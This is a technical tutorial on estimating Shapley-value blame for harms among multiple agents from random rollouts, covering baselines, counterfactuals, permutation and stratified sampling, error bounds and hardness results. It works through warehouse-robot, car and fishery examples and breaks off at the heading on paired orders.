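# Estimating Shapley blame among many agents from sampled rollouts with random outcomes

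## Blame as a Shapley value over agents

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in his 1953 paper "A value for n-person games". In the textbook case the total is a profit or a cost, but machine-learning researchers have since applied the rule to other totals. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson et al., 2022) surveys these uses, such as ranking a model's inputs and valuing its training data.

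The total that a Shapley value divides can also be a harm. In a multi-agent system, several robots, vehicles or programs act in one environment, and when two vehicles collide or a simulated market crashes, the cause is often how their behaviours combined. An agent's Shapley blame is the harm it adds on average when it joins a group of the others. When computed from harm alone, this is narrower than blame in ordinary speech, because it leaves out what the agents believed, what they intended and what they would have had to give up to act otherwise. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) divide a group's blame by the same rule, but they first account for the agents' beliefs and for what acting otherwise would have required them to give up. They warn that even their notion matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

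### Rollouts, coalitions and coalition values

An agent is anything that chooses actions in the environment, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them based on what it observes. A rollout is one complete run of the environment with a given set of agents, and it yields one outcome. Policies and environments both involve chance, so a second rollout with the same agents can end differently.

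Computing blame also requires runs in which a baseline behaviour replaces the policies of some agents. The agents that keep their actual policies form a coalition S. The coalition value v(S) is the expected harm when exactly the agents in S keep their policies, meaning the average harm over an unlimited number of rollouts. If the harm either happens or does not, v(S) is its probability.

For example, let the agents be three warehouse robots, A, B and C, and let the harm be a collision during a shift. The baseline is no action, so a robot outside the coalition stays parked. Suppose the coalitions have the following collision probabilities:

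| Active robots | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| A | 0.06 |
| B | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.06 |
| B and C | 0.04 |
| A, B and C | 0.20 |

The 0.02 in the first row is background risk, since a forklift driver can still hit a parked robot. A and B are each a little dangerous alone and much more dangerous together, perhaps because they turn into the same aisle. Switching C on does not change the risk in any row.

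### The formula and its four properties

Imagine that the robots start work one at a time, in some order, and charge each robot with the rise in collision probability at the moment it starts. That rise is its marginal contribution. The order matters: A adds 0.04 if it starts first and 0.16 if B is already running. The Shapley value removes the dependence by averaging over every possible order. For n agents, the blame of agent i is

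φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(agents before i, together with i) − v(agents before i)].

Three robots have six orders.

| Starting order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

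Many orders repeat the same comparison, because the contribution of i depends on who came before it and not on how they lined up. Collecting the repeats gives the subset form:

φ(i) = the sum, over every coalition S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The weight is the fraction of the n! orders in which the agents before i are exactly the members of S. Those members can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the agents after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. For robot A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. So A's blame is 0.04/3 + 0.16/6 + 0.04/6 + 0.16/3, which is again 0.10.

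In the example, starting A alone adds 0.04, starting B alone adds 0.02, and starting both adds 0.18. The remaining 0.12 comes from their interaction and belongs to neither robot alone. Averaging over orders assigns 0.06 of it to each, regardless of which robot an engineer might think is more at fault for the shared aisle.

Four properties single out this way of dividing.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(everyone) − v(no one). For the robots, 0.10 + 0.08 + 0 equals 0.20 − 0.02, and the background risk stays with nobody. Many textbooks set the value of the empty coalition to zero, but Heese, Mücke and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions*, point out that this makes no difference to the shares, because a constant cancels in every marginal contribution.
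- Symmetry: two agents that add the same harm to every coalition of the others receive the same blame.
- Null agent: an agent whose joining changes the expected harm of no coalition receives zero. C is one.
- Linearity: if the harm is the sum of two harms, say collisions and spilled loads, an agent's blame for the sum is the sum of its blames.

Shapley's theorem, which Rozemberczki and colleagues restate, is that no other rule has all four properties. Linearity is the least obvious of these as a requirement for blame, but Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the same rule without assuming linearity or the null-agent property. The derivation instead uses a monotonicity condition, roughly that an agent's share depends on its own marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.

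Some simpler scores don't always add up to the group's total effect. The leave-one-out score compares the full group with the group minus one agent, so it needs only n + 1 coalition values. For the robots it gives 0.16 to A, 0.14 to B and 0 to C. These add up to 0.30, although the robots raised the risk by only 0.18, because the score gives the whole interaction to both A and B. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) lists symmetry, the null-agent property and linearity as properties of leave-one-out, but not efficiency. The same is true of the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

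Leave-one-out can also miss the whole harm. In an example that Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, a hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish, and all hundred do. If any one of them stopped overfishing, the fish would still die out, so every leave-one-out score is zero. The Shapley value instead starts from a baseline of moderate fishing and switches the fishermen to overfishing one at a time, averaging over all orders. The fish die out when the tenth fisherman switches, and each fisherman is tenth in 1% of the orders, so each gets a blame of 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern's own blame scores also depend on how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. If no two of them spoke the same language, the group's blame would be near zero, and so would each fisherman's share.

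### What stands in for a missing agent

Parking a robot is only one way to remove it from a run. The choice of baseline affects every coalition value except the full group's, so it also affects what the blame means.

If the baseline is no action, blame measures harm relative to the agent standing idle. If it is random action, the comparison is with an agent that has no skill or purpose, and if it is another agent's policy, the comparison is with a colleague. Other researchers use a safe action that an expert specified in advance, so blame measures departure from a standard of conduct. The strictest baseline is the best response, in which the absent agents act together to minimize the probability of harm, given what the coalition does. Blame then measures harm relative to what the agents could have achieved.

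*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the best response, and its main example makes the differences easy to compute. Two cars approach a junction in snow. A car that brakes may still slide, with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2, and the cars collide if neither stops. Neither driver actually brakes, so the collision is certain. The bottom row of the table below gives Mu and Najib's figures, and the other rows follow from the same sliding probabilities.

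| Stand-in for an absent car | v(neither) | v(car 1) | v(car 2) | v(both) | Blame, car 1 | Blame, car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action (rolls on) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random (brakes half the time) | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| The other car's policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotated safe action (brakes) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Best response | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

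Two of the five baselines assign no blame to either driver, even though their driving made a collision certain. In these baselines, the stand-in commits the same fault as the driver, so the fault cancels when the two are compared. Doing nothing is a poor stand-in for a moving car, though it is sensible for a warehouse robot. In the last two rows, braking could not have reduced the risk below 0.12, so no one is blamed for that part. Car 1 gets more blame than car 2 because its brakes would have worked more often.

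The safe action and the best response agree here only because braking is always the safest thing to do. If a lorry were close behind, the best response might be to swerve, but the annotated safe action would still be to brake. The best response also takes more computation to find, because each coalition requires solving a new planning problem for the absent agents.

Using the best response as the baseline also means that the blames for two harms need not add up to the blame for causing either one, because the best response to one harm can differ from the best response to the other. Mu and Najib give a condition for exact addition that is too weak. It requires only that the two outcomes exclude each other and that some behaviour keeps the probability of either happening below one. Suppose a single robot can take a left corridor, where it breaks a shelf with probability 0.4, or a right corridor,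 where it breaks a door with probability 0.4, and it goes left. Its blame for the shelf is 0.4, since it could have gone right, and its blame for the door is zero. Its blame for breaking one or the other is also zero, because the risk is 0.4 either way. A fixed baseline such as parking does not have this problem.

The choice of stand-in also matters in experiments with trained agents. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated Shapley values in Harvest, a game in which six agents gather apples and a tree stops producing them once it is picked bare. They divided the team's reward, around 450 units. Estimates that replaced a missing agent's actions with another agent's differed on average by 73.1 units from those with idle stand-ins and by 20.5 from those with random actions. The researchers preferred idle stand-ins because agents moving at random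 strip trees and so disturb the game for everyone else, but this reason is specific to Harvest, where standing still is harmless.

A baseline can also make blame negative. If C's normal route keeps it out of the way but a randomly moving C would sometimes block an aisle, then replacing the random stand-in with the real C lowers the risk, so C's blame is negative. The table of collision probabilities shows that C is a null agent only relative to being parked.

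Some papers define the coalition the other way round, as the agents that switch to better behaviour while the rest carry on as before. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) does this with the best response. For a given baseline, both definitions give the same blame, because switching agents to the better behaviour one at a time passes through the same groups as switching them back in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

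### Expected harm and a single event

Everything so far concerns expected harm. A's 0.10 describes its policy across all the shifts the robots might work. But after an accident, people usually want to know who is to blame for that particular collision. Heuillet and colleagues say that their Shapley values cannot explain a single episode or justify one action within it. Heese and colleagues make a similar point, quoting an older description of the value of a game as "an a priori measure", one that applies before anyone has played.

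The two can differ widely in the robot example. Suppose a collision occurred with all three robots active, and we want to know whether parking B would have prevented it. Rollouts show that 20% of shifts end in a collision with all three active and 6% with B parked, but no number of rollouts can show how much these two sets of shifts overlap. If every shift that goes wrong with B parked also goes wrong with B active, then 0.06 of the 0.20 would have happened anyway, and parking B would have prevented this collision with probability 70%. If the two sets don't overlap at all, parking B would certainly have prevented it.

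The gap is wider for C. The risk is 0.20 with or without C, so C could be irrelevant to every collision, or its timing could cause some collisions and prevent equally many others. C's Shapley blame is exactly zero, but the probability that parking C would have prevented this particular collision could be anything from 0 to 1.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) explain in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* why counterfactuals depend on an assumption when outcomes are random. Working out what would have happened in a particular run if one action had been different requires a structural causal model, which writes every state and action as a fixed function of earlier ones plus hidden noise. Changing the action while keeping the noise at its values from the actual run gives the alternative run. But several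 such models can reproduce the same probabilities and give different alternative runs. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, assume that the hidden noise acts in a monotone way. They note that a model of this kind can represent every process they consider, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactual answers and observed runs cannot refute it. Replaying a simulator with its original random seed also amounts to an assumption, because the alternative run then depends on the order in which the program draws its random numbers.

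*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to assign blame for a single car crash. It goes through the record of the crash stage by stage. At a given stage, some of the cars switch to a safe policy while the others repeat what they actually did, and from the next stage on every car drives safely. The method divides the probability of a crash from that point onward among the cars. Because this probability is calculated forward from a recorded state, ordinary rollouts can estimate it without recovering the hidden noise of the original run. However, it does not measure what would have happened in that same run.

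*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated societies of language-model agents after an extreme event such as a market crash. It treats single actions, rather than whole agents, as the players. The method reruns the simulation, repeating some of the recorded actions and replacing each of the others with an expert's safe action. An agent's score is the sum of its actions' Shapley values. Because the retained actions are fixed, an agent in the rerun never reacts to the changed situation, whereas an agent that keeps its policy does. Fixing actions and keeping policies can therefore give the same agent different scores, even when the safe action is the same.

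Neither kind of blame is a full causal account. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* explicitly uses "drove" as shorthand for an agent having a large share in the division, without claiming counterfactual causation. The robots' figures support a somewhat stronger causal claim, because parking a robot is a real intervention, but only about averages over many shifts.

### The number of coalitions and the two sources of error

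Each agent is either in a coalition or out of it, so n agents form 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. One agent's blame is computed from 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, but all the agents share the same coalition values, as Heuillet and colleagues note, so computing blame for every agent takes 2ⁿ values in total. The last column below gives the time needed with 1,000 rollouts per coalition, at one second per rollout on a single computer.

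| Agents | Coalitions | Orders | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2.2 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 12 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 33 years |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 36 billion years |

Counting actions as players makes the computation harder. Tang and colleagues checked their estimates on a small case with four agents acting over five time steps, which already has twenty players. Parallel computing makes twenty players feasible but does not help much with fifty.

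An investigator with more than a few agents therefore has to estimate blame from some of the coalitions, within a limited rollout budget (the total number of runs allowed). The estimate then has two possible sources of error, which Heese and colleagues treat separately.

One is coalition variance, the spread of an agent's true marginal contributions across coalitions. A adds 0.04 in half of the orders and 0.16 in the rest. Someone who knew every coalition value exactly but sampled only two orders might see 0.04 twice and report less than half of A's blame. C adds zero in every order, so any one order is enough to get its blame right.

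The other source of error is outcome noise, the variance of the outcome across repeated rollouts of the same coalition. Each shift either has a collision or doesn't, so a single shift cannot show a collision probability of 0.20. If we run one shift with all three robots and one with C parked, the difference between the two outcomes is −1, 0 or 1. A single pair of shifts can therefore make C look entirely to blame for a collision, or make it look as if C prevented one. Sampling more orders removes this error only if the extra orders also add enough rollouts to average it out.

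Noise in a coalition's measured harm averages out only if its mean is zero. Heese and colleagues show that otherwise a null agent's estimated share converges to the average error that its presence introduces. If the collision sensor gives false alarms more often when C is moving, C ends up with positive blame however many shifts the investigator runs.

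## Permutation sampling and its error bounds

The simplest way to estimate an agent's blame is to average its marginal contributions over a random sample of the n! orders instead of over all of them. To isolate the error from sampling orders, suppose that an investigator can look up any coalition value exactly, as in the robots' table. Estimating those values from rollouts would add outcome noise.

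Mann and Shapley sampled orders in this way in 1960 to measure voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed the method for cooperative games in general. It has four steps:

1. Draw one of the n! orders at random, each with the same probability.
2. Start with no agents active and add them one at a time in that order, looking up the coalition value after each addition.
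3. Credit each agent with the change in coalition value at the moment it joined.
4. Repeat for M independently drawn orders, and average each agent's credits.

All n! orders are equally likely to be drawn, so an agent's expected credit in one sampled order is the mean of its marginal contributions over all orders, which is the definition of its Shapley blame. The average of M credits has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased even when M is 1.

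One order requires n + 1 coalition values and gives one marginal contribution for every agent. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that each value between the first and last is used twice, once as the value after an agent joins and once as the value before the next agent joins. This takes about half as many lookups as finding the two values for each contribution separately. The values for no agents and for all agents are the same in every order, so an investigator who stores them needs only M(n − 1) + 2 lookups for M orders.

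The estimates also add up to the total harm, however few orders the investigator draws. In the order A, C, B, the credits are v(A) − v(none), v(A and C) − v(A) and v(all) − v(A and C). When they are added, the middle terms cancel, which leaves v(all) − v(none), or 0.18. The credits in every other order have the same sum, so the averages add up to it too.

A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are correct. With the hundred fishermen, each order credits 1 to the tenth fisherman to start overfishing and 0 to everyone else. After 35 orders, the estimated shares add up to exactly 1, but at least 65 fishermen have an estimate of 0 when their true share is 0.01.

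### How many orders one agent needs

Let σ² be the agent's coalition variance, the variance of its marginal contribution in a random order. The average of its marginal contributions over M independent random orders has variance σ²/M, so its standard error is σ/√M. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

Robot A's contribution is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.16. Both values are 0.06 from A's blame of 0.10, so σ² is 0.0036. Sampling orders is unnecessary for three robots, since eight lookups give the exact answer. But the formulas for a single agent do not contain n, so the figures for A also hold for an agent with the same distribution of contributions in a much larger team.

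Suppose the investigator wants the estimate to be within ε of the true blame with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives the number of orders this takes according to three formulas, at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The allowed error ε is 0.02 for robot A and 0.002 for a fisherman, a fifth of the true blame in each case.

| Method | Orders needed | Robot A | One fisherman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.96² σ²/ε² | 35 | 9,508 |
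| Chebyshev's inequality | σ²/(δε²) | 180 | 49,500 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) | 67 | 461,110 |

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws is close to normally distributed. Castro and colleagues used it for their error bound. In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues objected that the theorem is exact only as M goes to infinity, and that the extra error for a finite sample is unknown. For robot A, this extra error is small. Under the binomial distribution, the true chance of an error of 0.02 or more is 4.1% with 35 orders. It rises to 6.5% with 36 orders because an error of exactly 0.02 becomes possible.

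The objection is serious for a fisherman, because any given fisherman has a 70% chance of never coming tenth in 35 sampled orders. When that happens, all of that fisherman's sampled credits are zero and so is their sample variance. A confidence interval calculated from the sample then gives a blame of exactly zero with no margin of error.

Maleki and colleagues proposed the other two formulas, which hold for every M. Chebyshev's inequality requires only the variance σ², and bounds the chance of an error of at least ε by σ²/(Mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for M gives the Chebyshev formula. Hoeffding's inequality requires only the range r, the gap between the agent's largest and smallest marginal contributions, and bounds the same chance by 2 exp(−2Mε²/r²). Solving for M puts δ inside a logarithm, so high confidence requires far fewer samples than with Chebyshev.

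Neither formula always gives the smaller sample size. Robot A's contribution is equally likely to be at either end of its range, which gives the largest variance possible for that range, and Hoeffding needs fewer orders. A fisherman's contribution is almost always 0 and occasionally 1, so the range is large but the variance is small, and Chebyshev needs only about a ninth as many orders as Hoeffding. Maleki and colleagues also derive a bound for contributions whose range is large compared with the Shapley value, but its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate a sample size.

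An investigator rarely knows σ² or r in advance. If the harm either happens or does not, every coalition value lies between 0 and 1, so a marginal contribution can be anything from −1 to 1 and r could be as large as 2. With r = 2, Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 orders for an error of 0.02, instead of 67. If the investigator knows that no agent can ever lower the risk, r falls to 1 and the requirement falls to 4,612.

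Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, divide a model's accuracy among data points and use a range of 1 for each point's contribution. An extra data point can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. Their sample size is therefore too small by a factor of four unless something rules out negative contributions. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) has the right constant because it states the inequality for contributions between −R and R.

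### All agents at once

A 95% guarantee for each agent is not a 95% guarantee for all of them together. If each of 50 estimates has a 5% chance of missing, then on average 2.5 of them miss. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one estimate misses is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Allowing each agent a failure probability of δ/n therefore keeps the overall probability below δ, and Hoeffding's formula becomes

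M ≥ r² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²),

where r is now the largest range of any agent.

M grows slowly with n because n appears only inside the logarithm. With a range of 0.12, as for robot A, an error of 0.02 requires 137 orders for 50 agents and 191 for 1,000. The 137 orders for 50 agents require 6,715 coalition values, compared with 1.13 × 10¹⁵ for the exact calculation.

However, these figures keep ε fixed while the shares shrink. If 50 agents divide a harm of 0.18, the average share is 0.0036, and an error of 0.02 is more than five times that. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 54,727 orders. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they valued 20 training images from a standard dataset. They used 1,000 orders per estimate, and across 50 repetitions the estimates still varied too much relative to the values to set prices for the data. To reduce this variation, they controlled how many samples come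 from each coalition size.

The union bound can also give more orders than necessary, because it ignores how the errors are related. For the three robots it gives 87 orders, but the 67 needed for A alone are enough for all three. C's estimate is always exact, and the three estimates always add up to 0.18, so the errors in A's and B's estimates are equal and opposite. If A's estimate is within 0.02 of its true share, B's is too.

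Some researchers bound the error of the whole list of shares instead, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give a sufficient number of orders:

M = (2r²n/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

Here r is the range of the coalition values, so the marginal contributions can span a range of 2r. The formula follows from the union bound. If every agent's error is at most ε/√n, the combined error is at most ε, so we substitute ε/√n for the error and 2r for the range in the previous formula. Each order needs about n coalition values, so the total number of coalition values grows as n² log n.

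Li, Yu and Low (2026) show in *Adalina* that the logarithm of n comes from the union bound, not from the problem itself. They treat the errors as a single vector and use an inequality that does not involve the number of agents. Their estimator samples coalitions instead of orders and uses each coalition's value to update every agent's estimate, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to n.

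The same inequality applies to random orders. For small enough ε, M ≥ 4V ln(2/δ)/ε² is sufficient, where V is the sum of all the agents' coalition variances. For the hundred fishermen, V is 0.99, and 36,520 orders are enough for a combined error of 0.02, whereas the formula of Jia and colleagues requires 4.1 million. An ε of 0.1 would guarantee almost nothing here, because giving every fisherman zero blame would produce a combined error of only 0.1.

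### Stopping an order early

Agents added late in an order may hardly change the harm, so looking up the remaining values may seem wasteful. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced truncated sampling to skip them. They were dividing a model's performance among its training data, where each coalition value requires training a new model. Their algorithm compares the current coalition's value with the full group's. Once the gap is below a chosen tolerance, it stops and assigns zero credit to everyone left in the order.

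The justification is that another data point adds less when the model already has more data. *Who's responsible?* (2019), which extends the method to divide credit between the data and the learning algorithm, treats the resulting bias as one the user agrees to tolerate.

In the fishermen example, the harm stops changing once the tenth fisherman joins, so this rule lets the algorithm skip the last 90 agents in every order without losing accuracy.

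Stopping early can fail when an agent matters only if it joins late. Suppose a fourth robot, D, adds 0.01 to the collision risk, but only when A and B are both running. D's blame is 0.0033, because it comes after both of them in a third of the orders. With a tolerance of 0.02, the algorithm stops as soon as A and B are active, since the risk is then 0.20 and the full group's is 0.21. D therefore gets zero in every order, just like the harmless C, and sampling more orders will not change that.

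A smaller tolerance would catch D, but not every such case. The rule limits only the net harm it leaves unassigned. If one late agent raises the risk by 0.10 and the next lowers it by 0.10, the coalition value before they join already equals the full group's, so the rule skips both.

A second version of truncation can distort blame much more. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes the rule as stopping once any single marginal contribution falls below a threshold. Some of Ghorbani and Zou's prose reads the same way, although their pseudocode uses the gap to the full group. With a threshold of 0.01, this version stops whenever C joins in the three-robot example. In the order C, A, B, it gives everyone zero. Averaged over all six orders, A's blame falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and B's from 0.08 to 0.03. In the fishermen example, the first to join adds nothing,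 so the algorithm stops immediately and assigns no blame. This failure can be detected because the truncated shares no longer add up to the harm.

### What the hardness results rule out

Sampling is needed because a fast algorithm that computes every Shapley value exactly is very unlikely to exist. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) showed this in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, even for games with a short description, such as weighted majority games. In a weighted majority game, each player has a weight, and a coalition has value 1 if its members hold more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. A machine hall has the same structure if its fuse blows when the running machines draw more than half of the hall's maximum load.

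If a player in such a game has weight 1 and the others' weights add up to an even number, that player changes the outcome only when the players before it hold exactly half of the others' total weight. Computing its Shapley value therefore amounts to counting the subsets of the other players with exactly that weight, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Deng and Papadimitriou conclude that the computation is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

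Similar results hold for responsibility in software systems. In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) give a coalition the value 1 if its members can guarantee that the system never reaches a bad state. In their railway example, Alice can steer a train away from an occupied platform on her own, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together, so Alice's responsibility is 2/3 and theirs is 1/6 each. Computing such values is #P-hard in general, and even deciding whether a value reaches a given threshold is NP-hard.

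Approximation has limits too. *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* (Liben-Nowell, Sharp et al., 2012) proves that even a randomized algorithm cannot always tell whether an agent's Shapley value is zero with a reasonable number of lookups, even if adding agents never lowers a coalition's value. The proof compares two games. In one, an agent contributes nothing to any coalition, and in the other it contributes to exactly one coalition of half the agents. An algorithm that has not looked up that coalition cannot distinguish the games. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) uses a similar game, in which only one coalition has a nonzero value, to show that estimating every agent's share to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

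The sample sizes above still hold because they concern absolute error. With 50 agents, the hidden contribution in the proof by Liben-Nowell and colleagues amounts to a blame of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Sampling can show that an agent's blame is probably below 0.001, but it cannot show that the agent is a null agent.

Sampling can achieve a small relative error if harms compound, meaning that an agent's marginal contribution is never negative and never shrinks as the coalition grows. The agent then adds the most harm when it joins last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. Its largest contribution is therefore at most n times its blame and is not confined to a tiny fraction of the orders. Liben-Nowell and colleagues state that sampling 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders puts every estimated share within a fraction ε of its true value with probability 3/4. They later reported a mistake in their proof and referred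 readers to a corrected version in Maleki's doctoral thesis. Harms compound in the three-robot example but not in the fishing example, because the eleventh fisherman to overfish adds no harm.

A particular environment may be far easier than the worst case for its class of games. Deng and Papadimitriou stress that their findings depend on how the game is represented. If all harm arises between pairs of agents, for example, each agent's share is half the total harm from the pairs it belongs to. Even weighted majority games are manageable when the weights are small whole numbers. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Resnick and colleagues (2010) proved that no algorithm can do much better than sampling on games in general. In their simulated voting games, however, sampling was typically much more accurate than the bounds required.

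An investigator cannot assume that sampling will be as accurate in a new environment, because the orders already drawn provide little information about rare coalitions. The investigator must draw about 3/p orders to have a 95% chance of seeing a contribution that occurs in a fraction p of all orders. For example, an agent that raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 1 in 0.3% of all orders, and contributes nothing in the rest, has a blame of 0.003. A sample of 1,000 orders has about a 5% chance of including none of the orders in which that agent contributes.

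## Stratified sampling, paired orders and regression

In every order of the hundred fishermen, only the tenth to join gets any credit. Permutation sampling does not use such patterns. Several other estimators do, and they can reach the same accuracy with far fewer coalition values, although each does worse in some games. As before, we assume that the investigator can look up every coalition value exactly.

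### Sampling each coalition size separately

In a random order, an agent is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of agents before it, up to n − 1. Its blame is therefore an average of n means, one for each coalition size:

φ(i) = (1/n) × [μ(0) + μ(1) + … + μ(n − 1)],

where μ(k) is the agent's mean marginal contribution to coalitions of k others. Stratified sampling, which Maleki and colleagues proposed for Shapley values in 2013, estimates each mean separately. For each size k, the investigator draws m(k) random coalitions of that size from the other agents and averages the agent's contributions to them. The estimated blame is the average of the n results. It is unbiased if every size gets at least one draw, and its variance is

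(1/n²) × the sum, over all sizes k, of σ²(k)/m(k),

where σ²(k) is the variance of the agent's contributions to coalitions of size k.

The law of total variance shows what this gains. It splits the coalition variance σ² into two parts:

σ² = the average of σ²(k) + the average of [μ(k) − φ(i)]².

The variance σ² of a single contribution from a random order is the sum of the variance among coalitions of the same size, averaged over sizes, and the variance between sizes. The average of m such contributions has variance σ²/m. If the investigator instead draws m/n contributions at each of the n sizes, differences between sizes no longer add variance, and the estimate's variance is the average of σ²(k) divided by m, where σ²(k) is the variance among contributions at size k. For a given number of contributions, drawing equally from every size therefore never increases the variance, and it lowers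 the variance whenever the mean contribution changes with coalition size.

A fisherman's contribution depends only on the coalition's size. It is 1 for any coalition of nine and 0 for any other, so averaging one draw at each size gives exactly 0.01. Robot A's mean contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.16. Variation between sizes accounts for 0.0024 of the coalition variance of 0.0036, so drawing equally from each size cuts that variance to a third.

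Unequal draws can reduce the variance further. The variance is smallest when m(k) is proportional to the standard deviation σ(k), a rule called Neyman allocation. It then equals the square of the average σ(k), divided by m. Wu and colleagues derive this rule for valuing training data and prove that it never does worse than random orders. For robot A, only size 1 has any spread, because there is just one coalition of size 0 and one of size 2. Looking those two up once and using all other draws on size 1 reduces the variance to about a ninth of its value under random orders.

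The investigator doesn't know σ(k) in advance, and a poor guess can increase the variance of the estimate. Maleki and colleagues make m(k) proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3), so most draws go to large coalitions. Wu and colleagues recommend 1/(k + 1), which gives more draws to small ones. To compare these rules, suppose 50 robots form 25 pairs, and each pair adds a fixed amount of risk if both members are running. A robot then adds risk to a coalition of k others only if its partner is among them, which has probability k/49. The table gives the variance of one robot's estimated blame as a multiple of its variance under random orders.

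| Division of draws among sizes | Same number of contributions | Same number of coalition values |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3) | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| Proportional to 1/(k + 1) | 1.50 | 3.0 |

The last column is higher because neighbouring contributions in a random order share a coalition value. The stratified methods of both groups draw coalitions separately for each agent, so each contribution needs two coalition values of its own. In this game, stratification helps to estimate a single robot's blame, but random orders are better for estimating the blame of all 50.

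The two guesses are opposite because they rest on different assumptions. Wu and colleagues rely on the diminishing effect of extra training data, as truncated sampling does. Harm need not diminish this way, because robot A adds more risk when more robots are running. Maleki and colleagues let the limit on the range of contributions grow with coalition size. If the harm is a probability, contributions lie between −1 and 1 at every size, and the same reasoning leads to an equal number of draws for each size.

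Maleki and colleagues also conclude that their error bound for stratified sampling is smaller than the one for random orders once m exceeds (n + 1)²/4, but this depends on a mistake in the last step of the derivation. That step sums (k + 1)^(2/3) over all sizes, raises the sum to the power 3/2, and then replaces the result with the sum of k + 1, which is smaller. For 100 agents the two figures are about 47,000 and 5,050. Without this step, the stratified bound is more than four times the bound for random orders, because it adds the errors at different sizes as if they went in the same direction. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the variance formula is a better guide.

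The safer way to set the allocation is to first estimate σ(k) at every size from a small pilot sample. Estimating a standard deviation takes at least two contributions per agent and size. For 50 agents, that is 5,000 contributions or 10,000 coalition values, more than the 6,715 that permutation sampling needed for its whole estimate in the earlier example. A pilot built from random orders takes fewer values, since 100 orders use about 4,900 and give every agent an average of two contributions at each size. The final estimate stays unbiased if it uses only draws made after the pilot.

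A small pilot can also miss rare contributions. If an agent contributes to 1% of the coalitions of some size, two draws have a 98% chance of missing all of those coalitions. The estimated spread is then zero, and Neyman allocation assigns no further draws to that size. Every size therefore needs a minimum number of draws, regardless of the pilot results. According to Wu and colleagues, Castro and colleagues (2017) derive an allocation over both agents and positions in the order, and Burgess and Chapman (2021) avoid a separate pilot by using the variances observed so far to choose each new draw.

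### Pairing each order with its reverse

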